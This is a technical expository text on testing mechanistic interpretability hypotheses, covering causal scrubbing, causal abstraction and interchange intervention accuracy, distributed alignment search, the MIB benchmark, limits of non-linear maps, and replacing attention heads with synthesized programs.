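The team prefers to replace a component's activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because the claim under test is usually that the component carries no relevant information. This is weaker than claiming that the model could work without it. Suppose a model normally uses one component but has a backup that takes over when the first is inactive. Setting the first to its average could activate the backup and make the first look unimportant. An activation from another input keeps the first component active but gives it the wrong information, so the backup stays off and the model's performance drops.

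### The share of loss recovered

The usual score compares the scrubbed loss with two reference points:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%

The baseline is the loss when the hypothesis explains nothing. For induction, Redwood Research got it by running only the induction heads on unrelated text. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, so the hypotheses had a gap of 0.053 to explain. These scrubbed losses are invented:

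| Scrubbed loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 0.180 | 62% |
| 0.220 | −13% |
| 0.155 | 109% |

The share is negative when the swaps do more harm than the baseline did, for example because mismatched activations disrupt later components. It exceeds 100% when the swaps remove something that was lowering the model's performance. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the score of the right answer, so a hypothesis that ignores them might perform better than the model it describes. The team warns that the share is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses and is not very meaningful as a fraction.

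### The textbook account recovers 35%

The model in the induction experiment has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers identified L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads and L0H0 as a previous-token head from their attention patterns. They tested on web text but scored only predictions that followed tokens from a fixed list, chosen because earlier occurrences of those tokens tend to help predict the next token. They didn't check whether induction gave the right answer in each case, so the results also depend on how well the model selects when to use induction. Scoring every token gave lower shares.

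An attention head takes three inputs. The query comes from the current position, the key from each position it might attend to, and the value is what it would pass on from there. The QK circuit compares queries with keys, and the OV circuit handles values. The textbook account has a claim about each:

| Input to the induction heads | What should matter | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The token at B | 90% |
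| Query | The current token, A | 51% |
| Key | The token before B, supplied by L0H0 | 79% |
| All three together | | 35% |

In each test, everything else feeding that input came from unrelated text. The combined score corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, so the textbook account leaves out most of what makes these heads useful. The researchers asked some of the people who wrote the original induction-heads paper to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right. These experts evidently knew that the account was a simplification, and the test measured how much it omits.

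### Is the previous-token head a previous-token head?

The simplest test of the key would keep L0H0's contribution and scramble the other seven heads in its layer. The researchers point out that this would test only a localisation claim, that the induction heads rely on L0H0. It would not test the name, because L0H0 could score just as well if it attended two tokens back or to the first word of the sentence.

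They therefore added two restrictions that follow from the label. If a head always attends to the previous token, its attention pattern doesn't depend on the text, so the pattern can come from unrelated text. Also, only what the head reads from the previous position should matter.

A head's output is a sum over positions, each weighted by attention, and the second restriction uses two masks to split this sum into two parts. The first mask keeps the cells of the attention matrix just below the diagonal, where each token attends to its predecessor, and the second keeps all the other cells. The researchers computed the first part from the real text and the second from unrelated text, then added them.

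Suppose the real text contains "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the position of "ley" in the unrelated text, L0H0 gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token. In the test, the head's output at "ley" is therefore 0.8 times what its OV circuit produces from "urs", plus a remainder with no information about the real text. The 79% in the table is the score with both restrictions, so the label is a fair approximation of what the induction heads use.

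Some exceptions are easy to describe. In "I've", where the apostrophe is two tokens, L0H0 skips back from "ve" to "I". At a full stop, it often attends to the full stop itself. The researchers wrote a short rule for such cases, based on quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops, and took the attention pattern only from text where the rule gave the same result. Adding the rule to their final hypothesis raised the key score from 91% to 94%, although they call it "clearly somewhat wrong".

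The masks work because "previous-token" is a claim about where information comes from. None of these tests checks the claim that the induction head "copies B", which is about what the head writes. The researchers specified which connections matter in their induction graphs but not what the nodes compute, so the induction heads' OV circuits ran unchanged. Checking whether the head copies B still requires something like the copying score.

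### Four refinements

The researchers then revised the account four times:

| Version | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the layer-0 heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run four layer-0 heads without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
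| 4. Treat three of those heads as always attending to the current token, and restrict L0H0 again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first change accounts for the many layer-0 heads that attend partly to the current token. This attention alters the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to have learned to use the altered version. The second change allows for longer matches. When "Durs" appears again, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than one matching token would be.

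The third came from looking at L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5. At the word "Democratic", for instance, L0H2 attends to every earlier "Democratic" as well as the current one. An attention pattern from unrelated text would direct attention to the wrong positions, so the researchers let these three heads and L0H0 run normally. The score rose to 91%, but the hypothesis now specified almost nothing about what the four heads do.

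The fourth version puts a claim back. In the first layer, a head reads the same thing from every copy of a token, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" has the same effect as attending to the current one. The researchers replaced the three heads' attention with attention to the current token only, and took whatever this got wrong from unrelated text. The score fell to 86%, which they reported as their main result. (The rule about punctuation later brought it to 89%.)

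The method does not imply that the more specific hypothesis, which scored 86%, is better than the one that scored 91%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail, but Redwood Research gives no rule for weighing detail against score. The researchers decided that the extra claim justified a score five points lower. They had also noticed the odd attention patterns, thought of the reasons for them and written every hypothesis. Because the swaps followed from the hypothesis, they no longer had to design a new experiment for each idea or judge whether its outcome counted as support.

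Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, retested the textbook account on a model of the same design, using a different scoring rule. They scored every token and averaged the absolute change in loss, so that doing better on one token couldn't offset doing worse on another. The account explained 64.1% for values, 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys and 28.2% overall. A revision much like version 1 reached 48.6% rather than 62%, but the scoring rule and the choice of tokens both changed, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone. The key score is strikingly low because this first test let L0H0 read from any earlier position, and so didn't require it to be a previous-token head.

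### A score of 72% that loses to a constant guess

The second experiment used a three-layer model that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the hypothesis, L1H0 and L2H0 check that the string starts with "(" and has equal numbers of each symbol, while L2H1 checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. These claims alone recovered 93%. When the researchers also specified how the heads compute these checks, the figure fell to 72%.

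The 72% hypothesis has a higher loss than a program that ignored its input would have. Its loss is 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the original model and 4.30 when the answers are shuffled. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573 and, by the same formula, would recover 87%.

The researchers conceded that they should have included this comparison, but replied that the scrubbed model is still as confident as the original, so its mistakes greatly increase its loss. They said that lowering its confidence would probably make it much better than a constant guess. Its accuracy supports this, since it classifies 82% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. The explanation is partly right, but it captures much less than "72%" suggests.

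Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that when a model is usually right and very confident, a random baseline is so bad that even a poor hypothesis recovers nearly all of the loss. They suggest using the loss from guessing each answer at its overall frequency as the baseline instead. With that baseline, the 72% becomes −113%.

### Errors that cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small hand-built computations, where the right explanation is known. In one, a program adds four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses proposes an order. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of zero, and the loss grew with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

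Another case fooled it. This program adds up a list of numbers but always makes the total 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal chances. A false hypothesis claims that the last number doesn't matter, which allows these swaps:

| Real last number | Swapped-in last number | Original error | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
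| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 before and after, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Comparing the errors case by case would expose it, since half of them change. But a case-by-case comparison would also penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce noise in the model's behaviour on individual inputs, which is a reason to prefer averages.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, suggested another remedy in reply to these examples, which is to choose the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. Here that would mean always swapping in 1, which gives an average error of 3 and exposes the mistake. But as the people who built the examples note, a worst case might reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

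A false hypothesis can also supply the scrubbed model with answers that the original model had no way to work out. In an example from the original team, a model has to guess a random bit, 0 or 1. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0, so the model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones. Now suppose someone claims that the model can work out the answer in hard rounds. For a hard round whose answer is 1, the algorithm looks for other inputs to which the hypothesis assigns a 1, and half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess 1. The scrubbed model therefore gets half the hard rounds right, and its average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

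### Vague labels and near-synonyms

A hypothesis that claims very little is the most likely to score high. For the parenthesis model, the hypothesis "the output shows whether the string is balanced" recovers 100% of the loss, because it permits swaps only between outputs for strings with the same answer. *Practical Pitfalls* makes the same point about sorting. If a single node is labeled "sorts the list", the test can't show which sorting algorithm the component uses. One reply is that researchers can fix this by breaking the node into the steps of one algorithm, since a model that uses another should then fail. The share of loss recovered therefore means little unless the researchers also state how detailed the hypothesis was.

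Two equally detailed labels can also permit the same swaps, as "copies names" and "copies capitalised words" would on the IOI prompts. Redwood Research accepts that the method can't separate features that always occur together in the test data, and only weakly penalises confusing features that usually do. In the parenthesis experiment, the first version of the hypothesis left out the check for an opening "(" and still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but the researchers say they couldn't have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. They knew to add the check from their earlier manual analysis.

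The opposite problem is that the data may contain no permitted swap. Swaps require an exact match, and probably only one web page has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three others. Labels for continuous quantities have the same problem, because the method doesn't allow 0.50 to be swapped for 0.51.

People also decide how to draw the model's graph. For example, splitting L0H0 into a previous-token part and a remainder left its output unchanged. The method allows any rewrite that preserves the output, including ones that have little to do with how the model works. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

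### What to make of a middling score

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote of the lower scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, worried that the method was too strict about what counts as a circuit. Shlegeris disagreed, arguing that if a hypothesis implies that certain swaps are harmless and they do harm, something in the hypothesis is false. He couldn't say how much that matters.

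He later concluded that the work's main contribution was a negative result, that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described. The team gave up interpretability research partly because of these results. He thought few others had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had worked well on some very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

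The standard is hard to meet even in models built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nearly all their weights set to zero. This made the circuits for simple coding tasks about 16 times smaller than in comparable ordinary models. They acknowledge that these circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and they used mean ablation instead. They also spent about a day on each of three circuits, removing unneeded parts and checking their descriptions by hand with activation patching.

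Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the model. One of these three circuits passed that kind of test. It determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two, and one of its heads is labelled as averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the label is right, a longer list should dilute the signal until the model mistakes a nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the model made that mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had labelled, made it too.

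## Matching a labelled algorithm to the network

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not hurt the model's performance if the labels are correct. But if some heads store the position of the repeated name, a researcher should also be able to give them the wrong position and predict which wrong name the model will produce. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, covers predictions of this kind. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a common foundation for interpretability methods, including ablation, activation patching and causal scrubbing.

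### An algorithm, a network and a map

The first step is to write the label as a small causal model, a list of named variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. In Geiger and colleagues' main example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and its last step compares them.

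A map then connects the algorithm's variables to the network. It assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with a rule for reading the variable's value from the group's activations, and may leave other neurons unassigned. Suppose we change the network's activations, let it run, and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we always get the same result by translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

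Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the shapes task, with four neurons for the first comparison and four for the second. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 ways to run one input with its first comparison taken from another. The network and the algorithm give the same output in all of these cases, and in all 531,441 cases where both comparisons come from other inputs.

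In a trained network, a variable is usually spread over neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons store a variable as their sum, while their difference stores something else. Their activations are 3 and 1 on one input, and 2 and 6 on another. Copying one neuron's activation from the second input to the first would change both the sum and the difference. The sums and differences are (4, 2) for the first input and (8, −4) for the second. Replacing only the first input's sum with the second's gives (8, 2), which converts back to activations of 5 and 3.

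Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable change of coordinates automatically. It trains a rotation of the activations until swaps in the new coordinates change the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues used it to match the shapes algorithm to a trained network whose weights did not show how it worked.

### Interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task

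An interchange intervention runs a base prompt but gives one variable the value it has on a source prompt. The researcher does this in both the algorithm and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which both give the same answer:

IIA = swaps with matching answers / all swaps tested

A toy algorithm for the IOI task needs three variables:

- N, the first two names in order;
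- P, the place of the repeated name, 1 or 2;
- A, the answer, which is the name in the other place.

For "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", N is (Mary, John), P is 2 and A is Mary. If a swap sets P to 1, A becomes John. A rival algorithm uses T, the repeated name itself, instead of P, and outputs the name in N that is not T.

Suppose each algorithm claims that its middle variable is in the output of the S-inhibition heads. The IOI study's formula for patching those heads, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, gives GPT-2 small's average response to four sources:

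| Source prompt | Prediction from P | Prediction from T | Mary minus John | GPT-2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Mary | 3.30 | Mary |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | John | −3.30 | John |
| John and Mary … John | John | Mary | −1.32 | John |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | John | 1.32 | Mary |

If every prompt followed the average, P would have an IIA of 4/4, or 100%, and T an IIA of 2/4, or 50%. The labels' scores differ only because of the last two sources, so a researcher who used only the first two would have given both labels 100%.

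The 100% IIA also overstates how well the algorithm with P matches the network. Reversing the token signal moves the logit difference by about 2 but never changes the answer, so IIA does not measure this effect. The algorithm with P is the better of the two, but it still leaves out the heads' token signal.

### Why causal scrubbing can give a different verdict

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each test in this family accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. One reason is that causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to decide which swaps to make. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it never intervenes on the hypothesis, so it never compares the network's answer with the one that changing a variable in the hypothesis should produce.

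Consider a network that reads IOI prompts and outputs the place of the correct name, 1 or 2. Someone proposes that it finds the place of the repeated name and outputs that, which is exactly backwards. Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between prompts where the repeated name is in the same place. The network gives the same answer to all such prompts, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Its IIA is 0%, because after every swap the algorithm says 1 where the network says 2, or the reverse. (Comparing their answers on ordinary prompts would expose this mistake too, but causal scrubbing doesn't require that comparison.)

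Causal scrubbing can also be a stricter test than an interchange intervention. When one component feeds two later ones, causal scrubbing can give each of them the component's activation from a different text, whereas an interchange intervention gives both the same activation. Errors that would have cancelled out later in the network may then show up in its answer.

Both tests check only the final output. If a network answers "Mary" to everything, they would accept a hypothesis with elaborate intermediate steps, as long as it then ignores them and answers "Mary". The full definition of causal abstraction would reject this hypothesis if the network's internal values didn't follow those steps, but checking that requires an explicit rule for reading the values.

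### Four axioms for checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require such rules. They divide the network and the proposed program into the same number of steps. For each step, the researcher supplies one function that reads the program's values from the network's activations and another that writes such values back as activations. Four axioms then limit how often the two may disagree:

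1. Prefix equivalence: run both from the start to the end of a given step. The values read from the network should match the program's.
2. Component equivalence: read the network's values just before a step and run only that step of the program. The result should match the values read from the network just after it.
3. Prefix replaceability: run the program up to the end of a step, write its values into the network, and let the network finish. The final answer should stay the same.
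4. Component replaceability: replace a single step of the network with the program's version. The final answer should again stay the same.

Each axiom has an error rate, ε, the share of inputs on which the comparison fails. Testing each step separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to half of them.

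Palumbo and colleagues argue that earlier methods mostly neglect the first two axioms. IIA compares answers after a swap without checking that the intermediate values agree. They also propose two axioms under which a compiler should be able to turn the program back into the original network, or at least into one with the same architecture. They consider these two hard to establish and did not test them.

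### The 2-SAT network

Their main case study is a small transformer that they trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. A formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The two-layer network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

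The researchers reconstructed its algorithm in three steps:

1. The first layer parses the formula. The second term of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first term, which brings the clause together at one position.
2. The second layer checks assignments. Only 34 of its 512 hidden MLP neurons matter to the answer, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". How active each one is depends on which assignments satisfy the formula.
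3. The output combines the neurons with a logical OR, since one strongly active neuron is enough to produce "satisfiable".

The researchers wrote two sets of labels for the 34 neurons. In the simple set, each label lists assignments, and the neuron turns on if any of them satisfies the formula. But some neurons become less active when certain assignments satisfy it, which a list can't express. For the second set, the researchers therefore trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict whether its activation would exceed 0.5.

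To read a clause from the first layer, they compared the activations at its second term with a typical vector for every possible clause and took the closest. To read a neuron, they counted it as on above 0.5. To write one back, they set it to 2 for on and 0 for off. These are the resulting error rates, each an upper limit at 95% confidence:

| Axiom | Parse clauses | Check assignments: simple labels | Check assignments: decision trees | Final OR |
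|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% | 0.3% simple, 1.3% trees |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% simple, 1.3% trees |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The simple labels describe the neurons less accurately than the decision trees do, but they preserve the network's answers better. A test based only on answers would therefore rank the less accurate description higher. This is probably because the OR needs at least one neuron to be on, no matter which one. The equivalence scores are also strict, since a formula counts as an error if the labels are wrong about even one of the 34 neurons.

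The results in the table depend on several choices the researchers made. They treated "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause. If they had required the order to match, the parsing error would have been 84.9% instead of 0.004%. They justify this choice by saying that order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer. They also wrote 2 for an active neuron. Without this amplification, the prefix replaceability error in the second step rose to 13.5% for the simple labels and 24.9% for the trees.

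The definition of a match mattered even more in their other case study, a network that adds numbers modulo 113. Other researchers had already worked out its algorithm, whose intermediate values are continuous. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches when they counted two values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the error was 100% for the same network and proposed algorithm.

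### How well methods find a named variable

Both of those case studies used small networks. One track of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether methods can find named variables in ordinary language models. An entrant supplies a location in the model, a way of re-expressing the activations there, and a choice of which resulting features hold the variable. The track scores most tasks by IIA, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

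One task is two-digit addition, and the variable is whether to carry a one. The base prompt might be 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source prompt 30 + 47, which doesn't. With the carry switched off, the algorithm answers 32 instead of 42 on the base prompt. If the entrant has found the features that represent the carry, replacing their values with those from the source prompt should make the model answer 32 as well.

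In the multiple-choice tasks, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. The source prompt can have the right option in a different position and use different letters. If the swapped features hold the position, the model should answer with the base prompt's letter at the source's position, but if they hold the answer itself, it should give the source's letter. A third task tests whether a method can change one fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing others, such as its country or language.

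The table compares DAS with simply swapping the whole activation vector, at the best-scoring layer for each:

| Task and variable | Gemma-2 2B: DAS | Gemma-2 2B: whole vector | Llama-3.1 8B: DAS | Llama-3.1 8B: whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about colours: place of the right option | 93% | 77% | 91% | 68% |
| School science questions: place of the right option | 88% | 74% | 84% | 72% |
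| Cities: continent | 85% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Cities: country | 67% | 57% | 64% | 53% |
| Cities: language | 70% | 56% | 70% | 57% |
| Addition: carry | 35% | 35% | 65% | 45% |

In a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the score on the colour questions reached 100%, but swapping the whole vector already gave 99%. DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to learn its features. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features without being given a target variable, did no better than individual neurons.

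The carry results are much weaker. Gemma's are at chance, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store one in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A low IIA doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it tests a variable and a type of map together.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small represent position and token separately on the IOI task. They scored this by predicted logit differences, which can capture changes that IIA misses because the answer stays the same. The best assignment of whole heads put position in L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, and token in L8H10. This assignment would split heads that the original study grouped under one name.

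Using DAS to choose features within the heads reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for token. The typical error is still roughly 1.5 logits, compared with the correct name's average lead of 3.56 in the original study. The two variables can be partly separated, but the algorithm is far from predicting each response accurately.

Mueller and colleagues hoped that more complex ways of re-expressing activations would do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear methods. But with a powerful enough map, researchers can also find variables that the network doesn't use.

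### A map that does the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
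- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every prompt produces different activations, a complex map can recover the prompt from them, compute where the repeated name is, and output that position as the variable P. After a swap, the map can convert the new value of P into activations that make the network produce the required answer. The network and the algorithm then agree after every swap, but only because the map carries out the algorithm.

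In practice, a map can match an algorithm even to a network that can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the toy IOI algorithm. Its one intermediate variable records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". For the complex maps, they trained reversible neural networks to make the swaps work.

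Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task, but the complex maps reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA both before and after that point. Rotations reached nearly perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

The choice of map also changed where a variable appeared to be. In a task like Geiger and colleagues' shapes task, but with lists of numbers, the pairwise comparisons were easy to find with rotations in the first layer of a small network and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network makes the comparisons.

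The experiments also show limits to what such maps can learn. IIA on the IOI task was low when the test prompts used names absent from the map's training data. One algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first item and computes everything else from it at the end, stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and they describe the one in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

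### Who chooses the restriction

The obvious response is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions such as the rotations in DAS. Palumbo and colleagues give an example. Suppose a component stores 1/x and someone labels it "stores x". Tests that only swap activations can't detect the mistake, since two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x. An unrestricted reading function could hide the mistake by computing the reciprocal, but a linear function can't because it matches the reciprocal at no more than two points.

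Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. But allowing only linear maps means assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence against this in some cases. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build that assumption into the theory, partly because researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear "onion" form. A linear test would miss a real variable stored this way. It can also give false positives, since in Sutter and colleagues' experiments the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy at the task.

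Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but none settled how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the IOI task because the scores with those maps rise as the model learns, but they say they can't formally justify that intuition. They advise deciding case by case.

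Two computational checks can rule out the worst maps. The first is to test the map on new inputs. Mueller and colleagues, for example, keep a private IOI test set with names and objects that entrants haven't seen. The second is to train the same type of map on an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores. In the Pythia experiments, the eight-layer map would fail this second check and a rotation would do much better. Neither check determines how far the trained network must outscore the untrained one, or which new inputs are different enough to count. For now, the researcher proposing the label usually decides both, and also chooses the type of map.

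## Replacing a component with the program its label describes

Disputes about maps arise because someone has to decide how an algorithm's values correspond to a network's activations. There is less to decide with attention heads, because a head's attention weights already form a table with a row and a column for every token. A program that outputs the same kind of table can replace the head without any translation, while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the program describes the head correctly, the model should predict text about as well as before.

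In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this with every attention head in four language models, using another language model to write the programs.

### From attention tables to Python

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, an earlier project page, give three short examples of such programs: one attends to the next token, one to grammatically related words, and one to upcoming punctuation. The 2026 work produces the programs automatically:

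1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record where each head attends.
2. Summarise the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt, and ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the whole table. The function can call standard tools for arithmetic and grammar.
3. Compare each program's tables with the real ones, giving the worst possible score to any program that doesn't run.
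4. Show Claude the sentences on which the top program did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on new stories.

Fewer than 4,000 candidates, at a cost of about $150, yielded 1,664 programs, one for each head in GPT-2 small, BERT-base, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

One of the prompts is about L0H1 in GPT-2 small, which the IOI study classed as a duplicate-token head. It includes the example sentence '"He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile.' No word repeats, and at nearly every token the head puts almost all its attention on that same token, with weights such as 0.999 for "me" and 0.984 for "a". A program that always attended to the current token would fit this sentence almost perfectly, but it would leave out the behaviour the label describes, which is attending to earlier copies of a repeated token.

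### The overlap score

Hayes and colleagues report fit as intersection over union (IoU). If A is the head's real attention table and Â is the program's, then

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where both sums run over every cell. It is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place.

Every row of both tables sums to one, so if the program puts a share s of its attention in the right place, averaged over rows, then IoU = s / (2 − s). A score of 0.69 therefore means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place, and a score of 0.46 means 63%.

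All rows count equally, including those where the head has nothing to do. That matters a great deal for a label like "induction".

### An induction program on one sentence

This function attends to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or to the first token if there is none.

```python
def induction(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
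        after_match = [j + 1 for j in range(i) if tokens[j] == tokens[i]]
        target = after_match[-1] if after_match else 0
        attention[i, target] = 1.0
    return attention
```

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, including the comma. Only "John" and "to" repeat.

| Current token | Program attends to | What a real induction head would probably do |
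|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | "went" | Agree, since the induction heads in the IOI circuit attend here |
| Second "to" | "the" | Attend to "the" less strongly, because "drink to" and "went to" have only one token in common |
| Any other token | "When" | Agree, if it defaults to the first token when it finds no match |

The second row relies on the causal-scrubbing experiments, in which induction heads in a small model seemed to use matches longer than one token.

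Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real head gives 0.9 of its attention to "went" at the second "John", 0.3 to "the" at the second "to", and the rest to "When". The program's overlap with the head is 12 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 13.2 out of 14 rows, so its IoU is 13.2 / 14.8, or 0.89. A program that always attends to the first token, and so does no induction, has an overlap of 12 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 12.8 and an IoU of 0.84. The two labels describe completely different functions, but their scores differ by only 0.05.

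### How well the programs fit

For each head, Hayes and colleagues scored both the program written for it and the best program in the whole library for that model. An appendix gives lower averages than the main text:

| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 74% | 67% | 28% |
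| Llama-3B | 79% | – | – |

The best programs easily beat tables that spread attention evenly or put it on random tokens. BERT, which can attend forwards as well as backwards, was the hardest model to fit. Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles. But there were also more programs to choose from for the larger models, about 700 each compared with 144 for GPT-2, and that alone would raise the best score somewhat.

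Many of the best-fitting programs in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token. Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the information stored at the first position depends on the first token alone. A head that attends only there adds the same vector at every later position, whatever the rest of the text contains. Such a head is easy to describe but may be of little use to the model.

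### What replacement costs

The causal test inserts a program's table into the running model in place of the head's own attention. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in order of overlap, starting with the highest. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on the stories by as little as 16%. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss of accuracy. With a positional baseline, replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%.

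Across pairs of heads and programs, greater overlap, measured by IoU, also went with a smaller rise in perplexity. The rank correlation had an absolute value above 0.9 for every model.

For another control, the team sorted the programs into six categories and gave each replaced head a random program from a category other than its own. With a quarter of heads replaced this way, TinyLlama scored 48% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, and 25.5% on SciQ, which has four options. Both scores are close to chance. GPT-2 scored higher, at 56.3% and 38.5%. However, the categories weren't cleanly separated. The researchers wanted the average patterns of any two categories to overlap by less than 0.4, and none of the three models they checked met that condition. A "wrong" program could therefore be nearly right, so this control may understate the harm done by a wrong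 program.

Even a perfect version of the control would show only that a bad attention pattern does harm, not that the model needed the good one. Zero ablation of the same heads is more informative about whether it did. If the model does just as well without a head, a program that does no damage in its place is weak evidence for the label. Hayes and colleagues suspect something like this happened at low replacement levels, where some models answered more questions correctly than before. They compare the improvement to the effect of pruning (deleting unneeded heads).

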